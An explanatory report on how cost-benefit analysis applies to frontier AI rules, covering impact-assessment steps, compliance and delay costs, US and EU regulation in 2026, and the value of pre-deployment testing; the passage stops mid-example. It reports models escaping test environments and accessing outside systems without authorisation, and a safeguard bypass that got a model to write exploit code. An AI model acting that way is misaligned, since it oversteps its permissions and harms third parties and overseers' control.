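# Cost-benefit analysis of AI rules when the estimated net benefit may be negative

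## What an impact assessment is and why its answer can change sign

A regulatory impact assessment is a government's written estimate of what a proposed rule would cost and achieve, compared with the alternatives. Agencies in many countries write one before they adopt a major rule, such as one on car brakes or drinking water, often because a law or an executive order requires it. The central figure is the net benefit, which is the rule's benefits minus its costs. It counts in the rule's favour if it is positive and against the rule if it is negative.

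In the past few years legislators have begun to propose rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Cost-benefit analysis fits these rules badly because analysts have to value disasters that have not happened and medicines that nobody has discovered, whereas an analyst who studies brakes can count past crashes. Gibson and Tang, two researchers at the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that proposals to regulate AI are hard to assess with standard cost-benefit analysis because the costs and benefits are so uncertain and the possible harm is close to existential. Estimates for a single rule can range from a large loss to a large gain.

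### The steps of an assessment

An analyst starts an assessment by describing the harm and explaining why companies will not prevent it on their own. For frontier models, the usual explanation is that a developer collects the revenue from an early release, while other people bear most of the damage if the model helps someone attack a hospital's computers. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the competing developers, adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

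The analyst next sets the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. The situation today is not a good substitute, because frontier AI changes so quickly that a before-and-after comparison would mix the rule's effects with everything else that happened in between. The baseline also includes what companies would do voluntarily. For example, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes a November 2026 message in which Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Because no rule caused that delay, an analyst cannot count it as a cost of a later rule or count the resulting safety as one of the rule's benefits.

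The analyst then lists alternatives, such as doing nothing, a voluntary scheme, a duty to publish information, or a test that a model must pass. The list should also include variants of the same idea. President Trump signed an executive order on early government access to frontier models on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after he declined to sign a very similar draft. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the only substantive difference was the length of access, which was 90 days in the draft and 30 in the order. An assessment would estimate the costs and benefits of each length separately.

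The next step is to estimate the rule's benefits and costs, terms that can mislead here. The benefits of a rule on AI are mostly harms avoided. The costs include the wages of testers and lawyers, but also the benefits of AI that the rule delays or prevents. If the rule delays a cure for a disease, for example, the health benefits lost through the delay count as a cost.

An avoided harm has two parts, a probability and a size:

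benefit = (probability of harm without the rule − probability with it) × size of the harm

Suppose, with invented figures, that a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage and that a testing rule costs $50 million. If the rule lowers the probability of the catastrophe by one in 10,000, its benefit is $100 million and its net benefit is $50 million. If it lowers the probability by one in 100,000, its benefit is $10 million and its net benefit is negative $40 million. An analyst could not determine from past events which of those two reductions is right.

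When a 30-day review delays a new model, users keep the old one, so the public loses only the difference in value between the two for a month. The loss grows if the developer uses each model to build the next one, because the delay then carries over to later models. It also grows if foreign developers do not wait. Amodei warns that not building AI could place it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and a long delay raises a milder version of that worry.

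Costs and benefits also tend to rise together. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and that people could misuse it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expects an impact "perhaps 10x that of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed" (The Indian Express, *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years*). Both men sell the technology, and an analyst should not treat their forecasts as data, but the forecasts illustrate why the two sides are linked. If AI turns out to be very powerful, a month's delay forgoes more benefit, and a danger caught in testing would have done more damage. Assuming a more capable technology therefore widens the range of estimates at both ends and does little to show where in that range the truth lies.

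Costs and benefits fall in different years, so the analyst discounts them, meaning that a dollar next year counts for slightly less than a dollar now. With B and C for the benefits and costs in year t, and r for the discount rate:

net benefit = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

Take a test programme that costs $60 million today and averts $100 million of damage ten years from now. At a discount rate of 3% the averted damage is worth $74 million today, and the programme gains $14 million. At 7% it is worth $51 million, and the programme loses $9 million. The sign has flipped without anyone changing a single belief about AI. (The rate matters less if Hassabis is right that human-level AI is only a few years away, since the gains and harms would then arrive soon.)

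Last, the analyst compares the alternatives. The rule with the highest net benefit usually ranks first, but a decision-maker may also care who pays, who gains, and which effects the analyst could not express in money.

### Three findings that sound alike

"This rule may do more harm than good" can describe three quite different results.

A negative estimated net benefit may mean that the point estimate, the analyst's single best figure, is below zero. For example, a labelling rule might cost $50 million a year and prevent $30 million of harm. That result counts against the rule, but the range around it may extend above zero, so a reader should ask for the range before rejecting the proposal.

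Saying that a rule's net benefit may be negative can mean that the point estimate is positive but the range around it includes a loss. For example, an audit rule might have a best estimate of +$40 million a year and a range from −$20 million to +$100 million. If the range rests on decent data, the analyst can work out the probability of loss, meaning the chance that the net benefit is below zero. Many sensible rules and investments carry some probability of loss.

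The sign may also depend on one disputed assumption. For example, a testing rule might have a net benefit of $300 million a year if the tests catch dangers that companies would miss, but a net cost of $80 million if companies would have caught them anyway. Reporting only the average, a gain of $110 million, gives readers a figure that nobody in the dispute believes and hides what they need to know about the disagreement.

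Under plausible assumptions, the net benefit of both the audit rule and the testing rule could be positive or negative. More data of the same kind will usually narrow the range of estimates for the audit rule. The sign for the testing rule depends on a disputed assumption, so someone has to find evidence on that assumption or the decision-maker has to act without it.

### Risk and Knightian uncertainty

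In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where outcomes have well-founded probabilities, from what is now called Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can give such probabilities. An insurer with records of a million houses faces risk, because it knows roughly how many will burn next year. An analyst facing Knightian uncertainty can still produce a probability for a loss by naming the odds at which they would bet, as some decision theorists point out. But odds named under pressure are not evidence, and two informed people may name odds a thousandfold apart.

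Frontier AI involves both risk and uncertainty. After a few reviews, analysts can treat the hours that testers work and the days that a review takes as matters of risk. Some harms are also becoming matters of risk, because each documented incident gives analysts something to count. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, note that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, dangers that were once hypothetical. But analysts have no such incidents to draw on for a catastrophe caused by a model more capable than any that exists today. Hassabis concedes this uncertainty in an essay reported by The Indian Express: "Nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here".

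Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, so the chance of disaster is not fixed like the odds in a throw of dice. If he is right, the analyst needs to estimate two probabilities of disaster, one with the rule and one without it, but can only ever observe what happens in one of those cases.

Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy and one that waits for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Gibson and Tang favor caution, but they also want governments to keep rules flexible and reopen decisions as evidence arrives.

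### What pre-deployment testing involves

Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before release. The developer gives evaluators access to the model and sometimes information about its training and safeguards. The evaluators set it tasks that stand in for real harms, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw or helping with a step towards a biological or chemical weapon. They also look for signs of deception and try to get past the model's safeguards. Then they compare the results with a threshold. The developer may release the model, add protections and test again, or hold it back.

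These tests can cause harm, even though most of them run on computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. An assessment of a testing rule should count such damage as a cost if it comes from tests that companies would not have run without the rule.

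### Binding, voluntary and proposed rules in December 2026

The binding duties in the United States come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the biggest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). California's duties already apply, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Ramzanali and Lenhart add that frontier developers will shortly need outside auditors under a law in Illinois, and that California is about to start naming and supervising bodies that check AI for risks. None of these laws requires a government to test a model before its release.

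The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially (by attacking their safeguards), reduce the risks they find, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers do this work themselves, and no authority has to approve the model first. The lawyer Stijn Huijts points out that the Act generally doesn't cover models that a company uses only for internal research, or testing before a model reaches the market. The rules may therefore not cover an accident inside a laboratory.

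Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a scheme under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine stresses that the order disclaims any mandatory licence or permit, and notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, already tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under agreements with the major developers. On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A federal Super Intelligence Force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super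 Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

The companies are somewhat less free than "voluntary" suggests. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. A rival that saw this may decide to give early access rather than risk the same treatment.

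Hassabis's proposal has drawn more industry support than any of the others. In the summer of 2026 he called for a standards body funded by the AI companies and backed by the federal government, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* adds that independent technical experts would hold a majority on the board, that start-ups and academic systems would be exempt, and that Hassabis wanted the body to be operating before the end of the year. On 2 December, Ramzanali and Lenhart still listed it among the ideas that people had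 suggested.

The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had urged the Senate in 2023 to adopt something like the American drug regulator's process for weighing costs and benefits, also endorsed it in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart, by contrast, object that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law and is overseen by a public agency, and that no such law or agency exists for AI.

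Two bills in Congress would create binding federal duties. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports a review period of 30 days, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require a published safety framework, an annual independent audit and registration with a new federal official, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)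 quotes the bill. Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than either bill and includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, but Crowell & Moring expect divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The baseline for an assessment depends on how far developers would cooperate without a law. The June order and the American AI Security Act both refer to a 30-day period. If every frontier developer already hands over its models for 30 days, a mandatory review of the same length adds almost no delay and finds almost nothing new. It would still cover developers that would otherwise refuse, and give regulators power over those that would rather not fix what the testers find. An analyst will therefore estimate small costs and benefits if they expect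 full cooperation without the law, and large ones if they expect cooperation to break down under competition. The order is six months old, which is too short a record to show which expectation is right.

A safety bill can have a negative benefit if it replaces something stricter. As first drafted, the FRONTIER Act would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office, as cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Wherever the federal duties were weaker than the state duties they displaced, an analyst would have to subtract the lost protection from the bill's benefit. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is now rewriting the bill to override only less stringent state laws, which would largely remove that loss.

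## Estimates of what frontier AI rules cost and what harm they prevent

An AI rule can impose three kinds of cost on society. Companies pay for the staff hours, audits and software changes needed to comply. If the rule delays a release, users go without the new model until it comes out. And some products never appear, because the rule bans them or because their makers decide they are no longer worth developing. Official estimates cover compliance in the most detail. It is the easiest of these costs to count and, for a frontier developer, probably the smallest.

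### Compliance

California's assessment of its new privacy rules shows how officials arrive at a compliance cost. Two of the rules concern AI. One makes a business write a risk assessment before it handles personal data in ways that put people's privacy at significant risk. The other makes a business warn people, and let them opt out, when software makes important decisions about them, such as whether they get a loan or a job. The package also requires cybersecurity audits. For each rule Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, in effect multiplied three numbers:

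compliance cost = hours per business × hourly wage × number of businesses

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) traces the calculation. After talking to people in the industry, the economists assumed that a risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, or $6,768 per business at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to write one, so they calculated totals for a quarter, half and all of them: $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. Averaging these gave $207 million. For the rule on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming at $91.14 an hour and estimated a total of $835 million. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

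The whole package came to about $3.5 billion in the first year. Cybersecurity audits made up roughly $2 billion of that and the two AI rules about $1 billion.

Small changes in the assumptions change these totals a lot, as do changes in the scope of the rules. Rinehart objects to the averaging, arguing that the top estimate for a rule should assume that every business has to comply. If every business did, and each spent 360 hours on it, the automated-decision rule would cost $1.7 billion in its first year, twice the official figure. A business that hired a cybersecurity consultant at $148 an hour would pay $17,760 for its risk assessment instead of $6,768. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), the state's privacy agency narrowed the rules in May 2025, and its estimate of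 the ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion.

CalChamber (2024), which lobbies for Californian businesses, objects that the estimate counts only wages and payments to contractors and leaves out how businesses and consumers would respond. The objection is self-interested, but the gap is real. A company that dropped a useful product to escape the rules would have no compliance costs, so this method would record no cost from its decision.

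California's rules would apply to a frontier developer much as they would to a bank, as a business that handles personal data and uses software to make decisions. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act also covered the costs of rules on particular uses of AI, because the duties on general-purpose models were added later, during negotiations. According to Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), the Commission compared five possible regimes and chose one that sorts AI systems by risk. That regime would ban some uses, put requirements on high-risk systems and leave the least risky to a voluntary code.

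In a study for the British government, the consultancy Frontier Economics compared two hypothetical regimes, a central AI regulator and a set of changes to existing sectoral rules, with a baseline of no further AI-specific regulation. Its model covered bans, compliance costs, consumer trust, investment and the cost of running the regulator. The firm found that banning products would reduce the value of the AI market far more than any other measure. It also concluded that nobody could yet quantify the benefits of preventing harm, so it described those benefits in words and urged readers to consider them alongside the modelled results.

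That study did not single out frontier models either. British policy at the time was to regulate the use of AI rather than the underlying technology (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). In the consultants' model, a frontier developer would be one of more than a thousand AI businesses in the country.

The official cost estimate that comes closest to covering frontier developers is for a reporting rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the rule under an executive order from President Biden that has since been rescinded. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the bureau every quarter. According to Rinehart, the bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year, which is 333 hours per company if there are 15. The bureau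 gave no dollar figure, but at the $100.61 an hour that California assumed for lawyers, the industry's total would be about $500,000 a year.

Industry groups called the estimate far too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company rather than an AI laboratory, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company, roughly 17 to 24 times the official figure at that wage. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and got estimates from 280 to 1,140 hours, but these add little because they weren't based on payroll records. He cites more useful evidence from a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates, which found that one understated the burden by as much as $270 million and another overstated it by more than 12 million hours.

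Still, the dispute over hours hardly matters, because the rule is cheap even at the top of Wan's range, where 15 companies would together pay about $12 million a year. The rule's benefits would cover that cost if it lowered the annual probability of the invented $1 trillion catastrophe used earlier by one in 80,000. Whether it would do so depends on whether officials act on the reports.

### Delay and the suspension of June 2026

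A mandatory test before release could cost much more than a quarterly report, because it can hold up the product. Written as a sum, the loss from delay described earlier is:

cost of delay = days lost × (daily value of the new model − daily value of the best substitute) + knock-on costs

The knock-on costs include later models that also slip and security flaws that defenders find too late.

In June 2026 the American government interrupted access to two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. After the release, researchers at Amazon found a way round Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities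 and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

On 12 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. A formal letter at about 5:30 p.m. put both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

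On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day after an absence of about 19 days. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model too. The German broadcaster DW identifies that model as GPT-5.6 and reports that OpenAI was asked to restrict it to vetted partners.

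Anthropic's account doesn't estimate the cost of the 19-day suspension, but the direct loss to users was probably modest. They had a good substitute because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Mishcon de Reya, *Who pulls the plug*, 2026). They also had only three days beforehand to come to depend on Fable. *Total Recall*, which the research firm Forrester published during the suspension, judged substantial harm to large companies unlikely because most had not yet built the model into their products.

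An analyst could learn a little more from prices. From 8 July, subscribers who wanted Fable had to buy usage credits. The amount they pay for those credits, when they could use an older model instead, is a rough lower limit on how much more they value Fable.

Other parts of the cost cannot be estimated. For at least two weeks, Mythos's partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. The harm depends on how many flaws they would have found and whether an attacker found them first. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which may have slowed work on later models. The suspension had a lasting effect too. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter on requests, to block the technique that Amazon had found, and it admits that this filter stops harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

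The figure would be different for a planned review, even one that also lasted 19 days. A planned review happens before anyone has built on the model, and customers know it is coming. A sudden withdrawal interrupts work, and the fear of another one makes companies pay for backup systems. Forrester advises its clients to test fallback models in advance and list every process that relies on a single model. Those precautions cost money long after access returns. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of regulation by presidential pressure less stable than a statute. A law with a fixed timetable could therefore cost less per day of delay, although it would delay every covered model, not just one.

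### Products that nobody builds

Losses from abandoned AI models and products are harder to measure than losses from delays, because an abandoned product has no launch date to compare with and usually leaves no public record that anyone considered it. Frontier Economics tried to estimate part of this loss by modelling how bans and uncertainty would affect the AI market. It warned that the true cost could be higher because AI firms tend to be unusually productive, other industries use AI as an input, and its estimate left out the effects on research and development.

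The estimate also started from an uncertain market size. The consultants cite one source that put global revenue from AI software at $14.7 billion in 2019 and another that put global spending on AI at $50 billion in 2020. A rule that shrank the market by 5% would cost about $0.7 billion using the first figure and $2.5 billion using the second. Lost sales are also a poor measure of lost welfare. Customers who don't buy an AI product spend the money on something else, and if that is nearly as good, lost revenue overstates their loss. But if the missing product was a medicine worth far more to patients than its price, lost revenue understates the loss.

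Regulation can also enlarge a market. Frontier Economics found that if rules made consumers trust AI more, the extra purchases could offset a significant part of the cost, but it called the finding indicative because evidence on trust is limited. For frontier models, lost innovation could be the largest of the three costs, and the official estimates contain no usable figure for it.

### Harm avoided

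In its assessment, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) quantified only one benefit to business, a fall in cybercrime worth $1.5 billion in 2027 and an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years. It described consumers' gains from stronger privacy and less discrimination in words because it could not find reliable information to put a dollar value on them.

The average is so much higher than the first year because the agency expected the saving to grow fast. *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, a law firm's summary, puts the saving at $66.3 billion by 2036. These numbers are consistent if the annual saving grows by about half every year. If it stayed at $1.5 billion, the ten-year benefit would be $15 billion instead of about $190 billion. The summary also attributes the saving to the cybersecurity audits. The two AI rules alone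 would therefore show a first-year cost of about $1 billion and a benefit of zero, because the calculation excludes gains that nobody can put a dollar value on.

For a catastrophe caused by a frontier model, an analyst can split the earlier benefit formula into three factors:

annual benefit = annual probability of the harm × size of the harm × share that the rule prevents

Informed people disagree about all three. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) warn that powerful AI could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, and note that experts disagree about how likely this is. The ranges below are invented to show how such disagreements combine.

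| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| Size of the harm | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 100 |
| Share prevented | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Annual benefit | $10,000 | $50 billion | 5,000,000 |

Because the three factors are multiplied together, their ranges multiply too, and the highest estimate is five million times the lowest. Probability contributes most to this spread. If everyone agreed on the probability, the ratio would fall to 5,000, compared with 50,000 if they agreed on the size of the disaster and 100,000 if they agreed on the share prevented. The two ends of the range are unlikely if the factors are independent, since all three would have to be low or high together. But a more capable model could raise both the probability and the size of a disaster, which would make the high end more likely.

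Which assumption matters most depends on the harm. Probability matters most for harms that have never happened. Cybercrime is certain to happen this year, so the disagreement is about how fast the damage grows and how much of it a rule would stop.

Of the three factors, only the share of harm prevented can be negative. Disagreements about the probability or size of a disaster therefore change how large the estimated benefit is, but not whether it is positive or negative. If a rule increases the expected harm, the share prevented is negative, and a higher probability of disaster makes the rule look worse.

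The June suspension shows how hard it is to judge the share of harm prevented, even for a known danger. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also reports that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. If that is right, an attacker who lost Fable could have used another model, and a filter that stops 99% of attempts may prevent almost none of the harm. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. Officials may also have been worrying about the next bypass, which could have given attackers abilities that no other model had.

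Bommasani and colleagues want governments to draw on simulations, adversarial testing and incident reports as well as observed harms. Such evidence can improve estimates of the share of harm that rules prevent (the next section considers how accurate the tests are), and incident reports can show how often smaller harms occur. None of it establishes how often an unprecedented event would occur. That frequency contributes more to the spread in the estimates than any other factor, and more data will reduce the uncertainty about it most slowly.

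### How a rule can increase harm

Developers may move their work to places with weaker rules. Suppose that a rule cuts the harm from the work it covers by a fraction e. A fraction m of the work moves abroad, where it does k times as much harm as it did at home before the rule. If total harm was 1 before the rule, it is now:

(1 − m)(1 − e) + mk

With e at 20% and k at 1.5, total harm exceeds its level before the rule if more than 29% of the work moves. If k is 1, relocation can shrink the rule's benefit but cannot make it negative, however much work leaves. So critics who say that relocation would make a rule increase total harm need to show that the new location is more dangerous than the old one was without the rule, for example because laboratories there protect their models less well against theft.

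A government can weaken companies' incentive to move by regulating models based on where they are sold, not where they are built. The Commission's 2021 proposal took this approach by covering foreign suppliers. But customers can also switch to foreign providers. Forrester called it a mistake to react to the June suspension by buying a foreign model, but still told companies to explore providers in other regions as a backup.

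A review can also delay defenders more than attackers. It delays both if both rely on the newest American model, but only defenders if attackers use stolen or foreign models. The partners who lost access to Mythos 5, for example, were using it to protect their systems. Giving defenders early access reduces the problem, and in June the government let some of those partners use the model again before the public could.

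Rules may also favour incumbents. Based on California's figures, the first-year cost for a business subject to both AI rules would be roughly $29,000 to $40,000. For a company with $1 million in revenue, $30,000 is 3% of revenue, compared with 0.003% for a company with $1 billion. If small companies leave the market, more people depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one model affects more people at once. A size threshold can reverse the advantage to incumbents by exempting their smaller rivals from these costs. The California and New York laws on frontier models, for example, apply only to the largest developers.

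Large companies can also gain by helping to write the rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. It also set the bar for blocking a dangerous model so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill. An analyst would have to subtract any lost state protection from the bill's benefits, as with the first draft of the FRONTIER Act.

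### When a weak standard lowers safety

A safety standard for one company can give another company a reason to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this as a game between a generalist, which builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a use such as medical screening. The regulator first sets a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the generalist builds the model, and the specialist refines it. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

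In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The generalist brings the model to a level β₀, and the specialist can raise it to a final level β₁ but cannot lower it. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the generalist receives a share δ. The cost to each company rises with the square of the safety it adds, at a rate of c₀ for the generalist and c₁ for the specialist:

generalist's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

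specialist's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If revenue is 2 per unit of safety, the companies' split is fixed and equal, and the costs c₀ and c₁ are both 1, then without regulation each company adds safety until a little more would cost it as much as it earns. Each adds 0.5, so the product's total safety is 1.0.

Now suppose that the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.9 from the specialist and nothing from the generalist. The product already exceeds 0.9, but the requirement lets the generalist spend nothing on safety, because it knows that the specialist must bring the product up to 0.9 anyway. The generalist gives up a little revenue and saves its entire safety budget. The specialist still makes a small profit, so it complies, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

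| Regulation | Safety from generalist | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specialist must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Generalist must reach 0.6 and specialist 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With these numbers, a minimum that applies only to the specialist lowers safety if it is set between 0.75 and 1.0. Below 0.75, the generalist does better by investing as before. A minimum slightly above 1.0 raises safety because it exceeds the level the companies would have reached on their own. The weak standards that reduce safety are therefore those set slightly below what companies already do.

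The last row shows the paper's second result, that requirements on both companies raise safety and increase each company's profits. Each company gains when the other invests more, but neither can count on the other to do so unless the law requires it.

Laufer and colleagues find that the backfire occurs in a wide range of settings, as long as the generalist would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit without regulation. One of their examples has three specialists and products that vary in both performance and safety. In that example, a minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialists makes two of the three products less safe.

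How far this applies to frontier models depends on the assumptions. In the simple version, customers pay more for a safer product. That fits a hospital buying screening software better than it fits a biological attack, whose victims are mostly not the developer's customers. If safety against such an attack brings in little revenue, the developer would invest little in it without a rule, so a weak standard could not reduce that investment by much. Another assumption is that the specialist can make up for whatever the generalist leaves undone, but a company that builds a medical chatbot probably cannot remove dangerous knowledge of biology from the underlying model.

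The result is therefore most relevant to rules on those who use AI, such as the British policy of 2022 or California's rule on automated decisions. The state laws on frontier models and the bills in Congress avoid this effect because they put duties on the developer. The paper shows how the effect can arise but does not measure how often it does.

### The dispute over a national lead

Another objection is that the United States may lose its lead over China, and with it some of its security, if American developers wait for tests and Chinese developers do not. Vice President Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) collects these statements, calls the policy behind them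 the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it rests on three false assumptions.

Abiri disputes the assumption that a lead lasts. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so he argues that a country that gives up safety for speed gains only a brief advantage. Those figures date from early 2025, and a gap in test scores does not translate directly into a lead in months or in military strength. Anthropic's June 2026 report contains evidence for both sides. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could reproduce the attack that had alarmed Washington, but Anthropic also claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. Ordinary abilities seem to spread quickly, while the best models seem to keep a lead in the most advanced ones.

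A fixed delay also matters more when the lead is short. A 30-day review uses up a sixth of a six-month lead but only about 4% of a two-year lead. Abiri can answer that a six-month lead would soon disappear anyway, but his opponents can reply that six months is long enough to matter if the leader uses the time to fix its own vulnerabilities.

Abiri also disputes that regulation slows innovation much. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that well-designed ones can help companies develop products. Much of the research he cites is about pollution. One review found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. This is useful evidence that rules don't always hold an industry back, but it is less useful for judging a 30-day hold on a product that its maker may replace within months, because environmental rules usually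 give companies years to adapt.

Abiri disputes the remaining assumption, that racing ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri expects a race to bring more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, easier access to biological weapons later, and eventually systems that nobody can control. If both countries race, both face these dangers. This is a persuasive argument against abolishing oversight, but an assessment usually compares options that differ less, such as a 30-day review and a 60-day one. An analyst could agree with Abiri about the dangers of a race and still find that the extra 30 days cost more than the harm they prevent.

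The rapid spread of AI abilities also weakens the case for a rule that only one country adopts. If foreign developers can match an American model within a few months, an American test that keeps a dangerous ability off the market protects people only until a foreign model offers it. Even a test that works well would then prevent only a small share of the harm. That share would be much larger if China tested its own models for the same dangers.

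## What a pre-deployment test is worth

A test prevents harm only if its result can change what somebody does. If a developer would release its model after a bad result as readily as after a good one, the test uses up money and time and protects nobody. Economists therefore judge a test by its value of information, which is how much a decision improves, on average, because the decision-maker learns something first:

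value of information = expected value of the best choice after seeing the result − expected value of the best choice without it

Before costs, the value of a pre-deployment test is never below zero, because someone who learns nothing useful can carry on as if the test had not happened. The value is zero when every possible result leads to the same choice. After subtracting the cost of testing, the net value can easily be negative.

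### A worked case

Suppose that a safe model is worth $2 billion to society, a dangerous one costs it $60 billion, and 2% of new models are dangerous. (All these figures are invented, and the previous section explains why nobody can be confident about the size of the harm.) If developers release every model untested, the average value of a release in billions of dollars is:

0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 60 = 0.76

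Holding every model back is worth zero, so without a test society does better to release.

Now add a test that detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. If developers release only the models that pass, the average value rises to:

0.98 × 0.9 × 2 − 0.02 × 0.2 × 60 = 1.52

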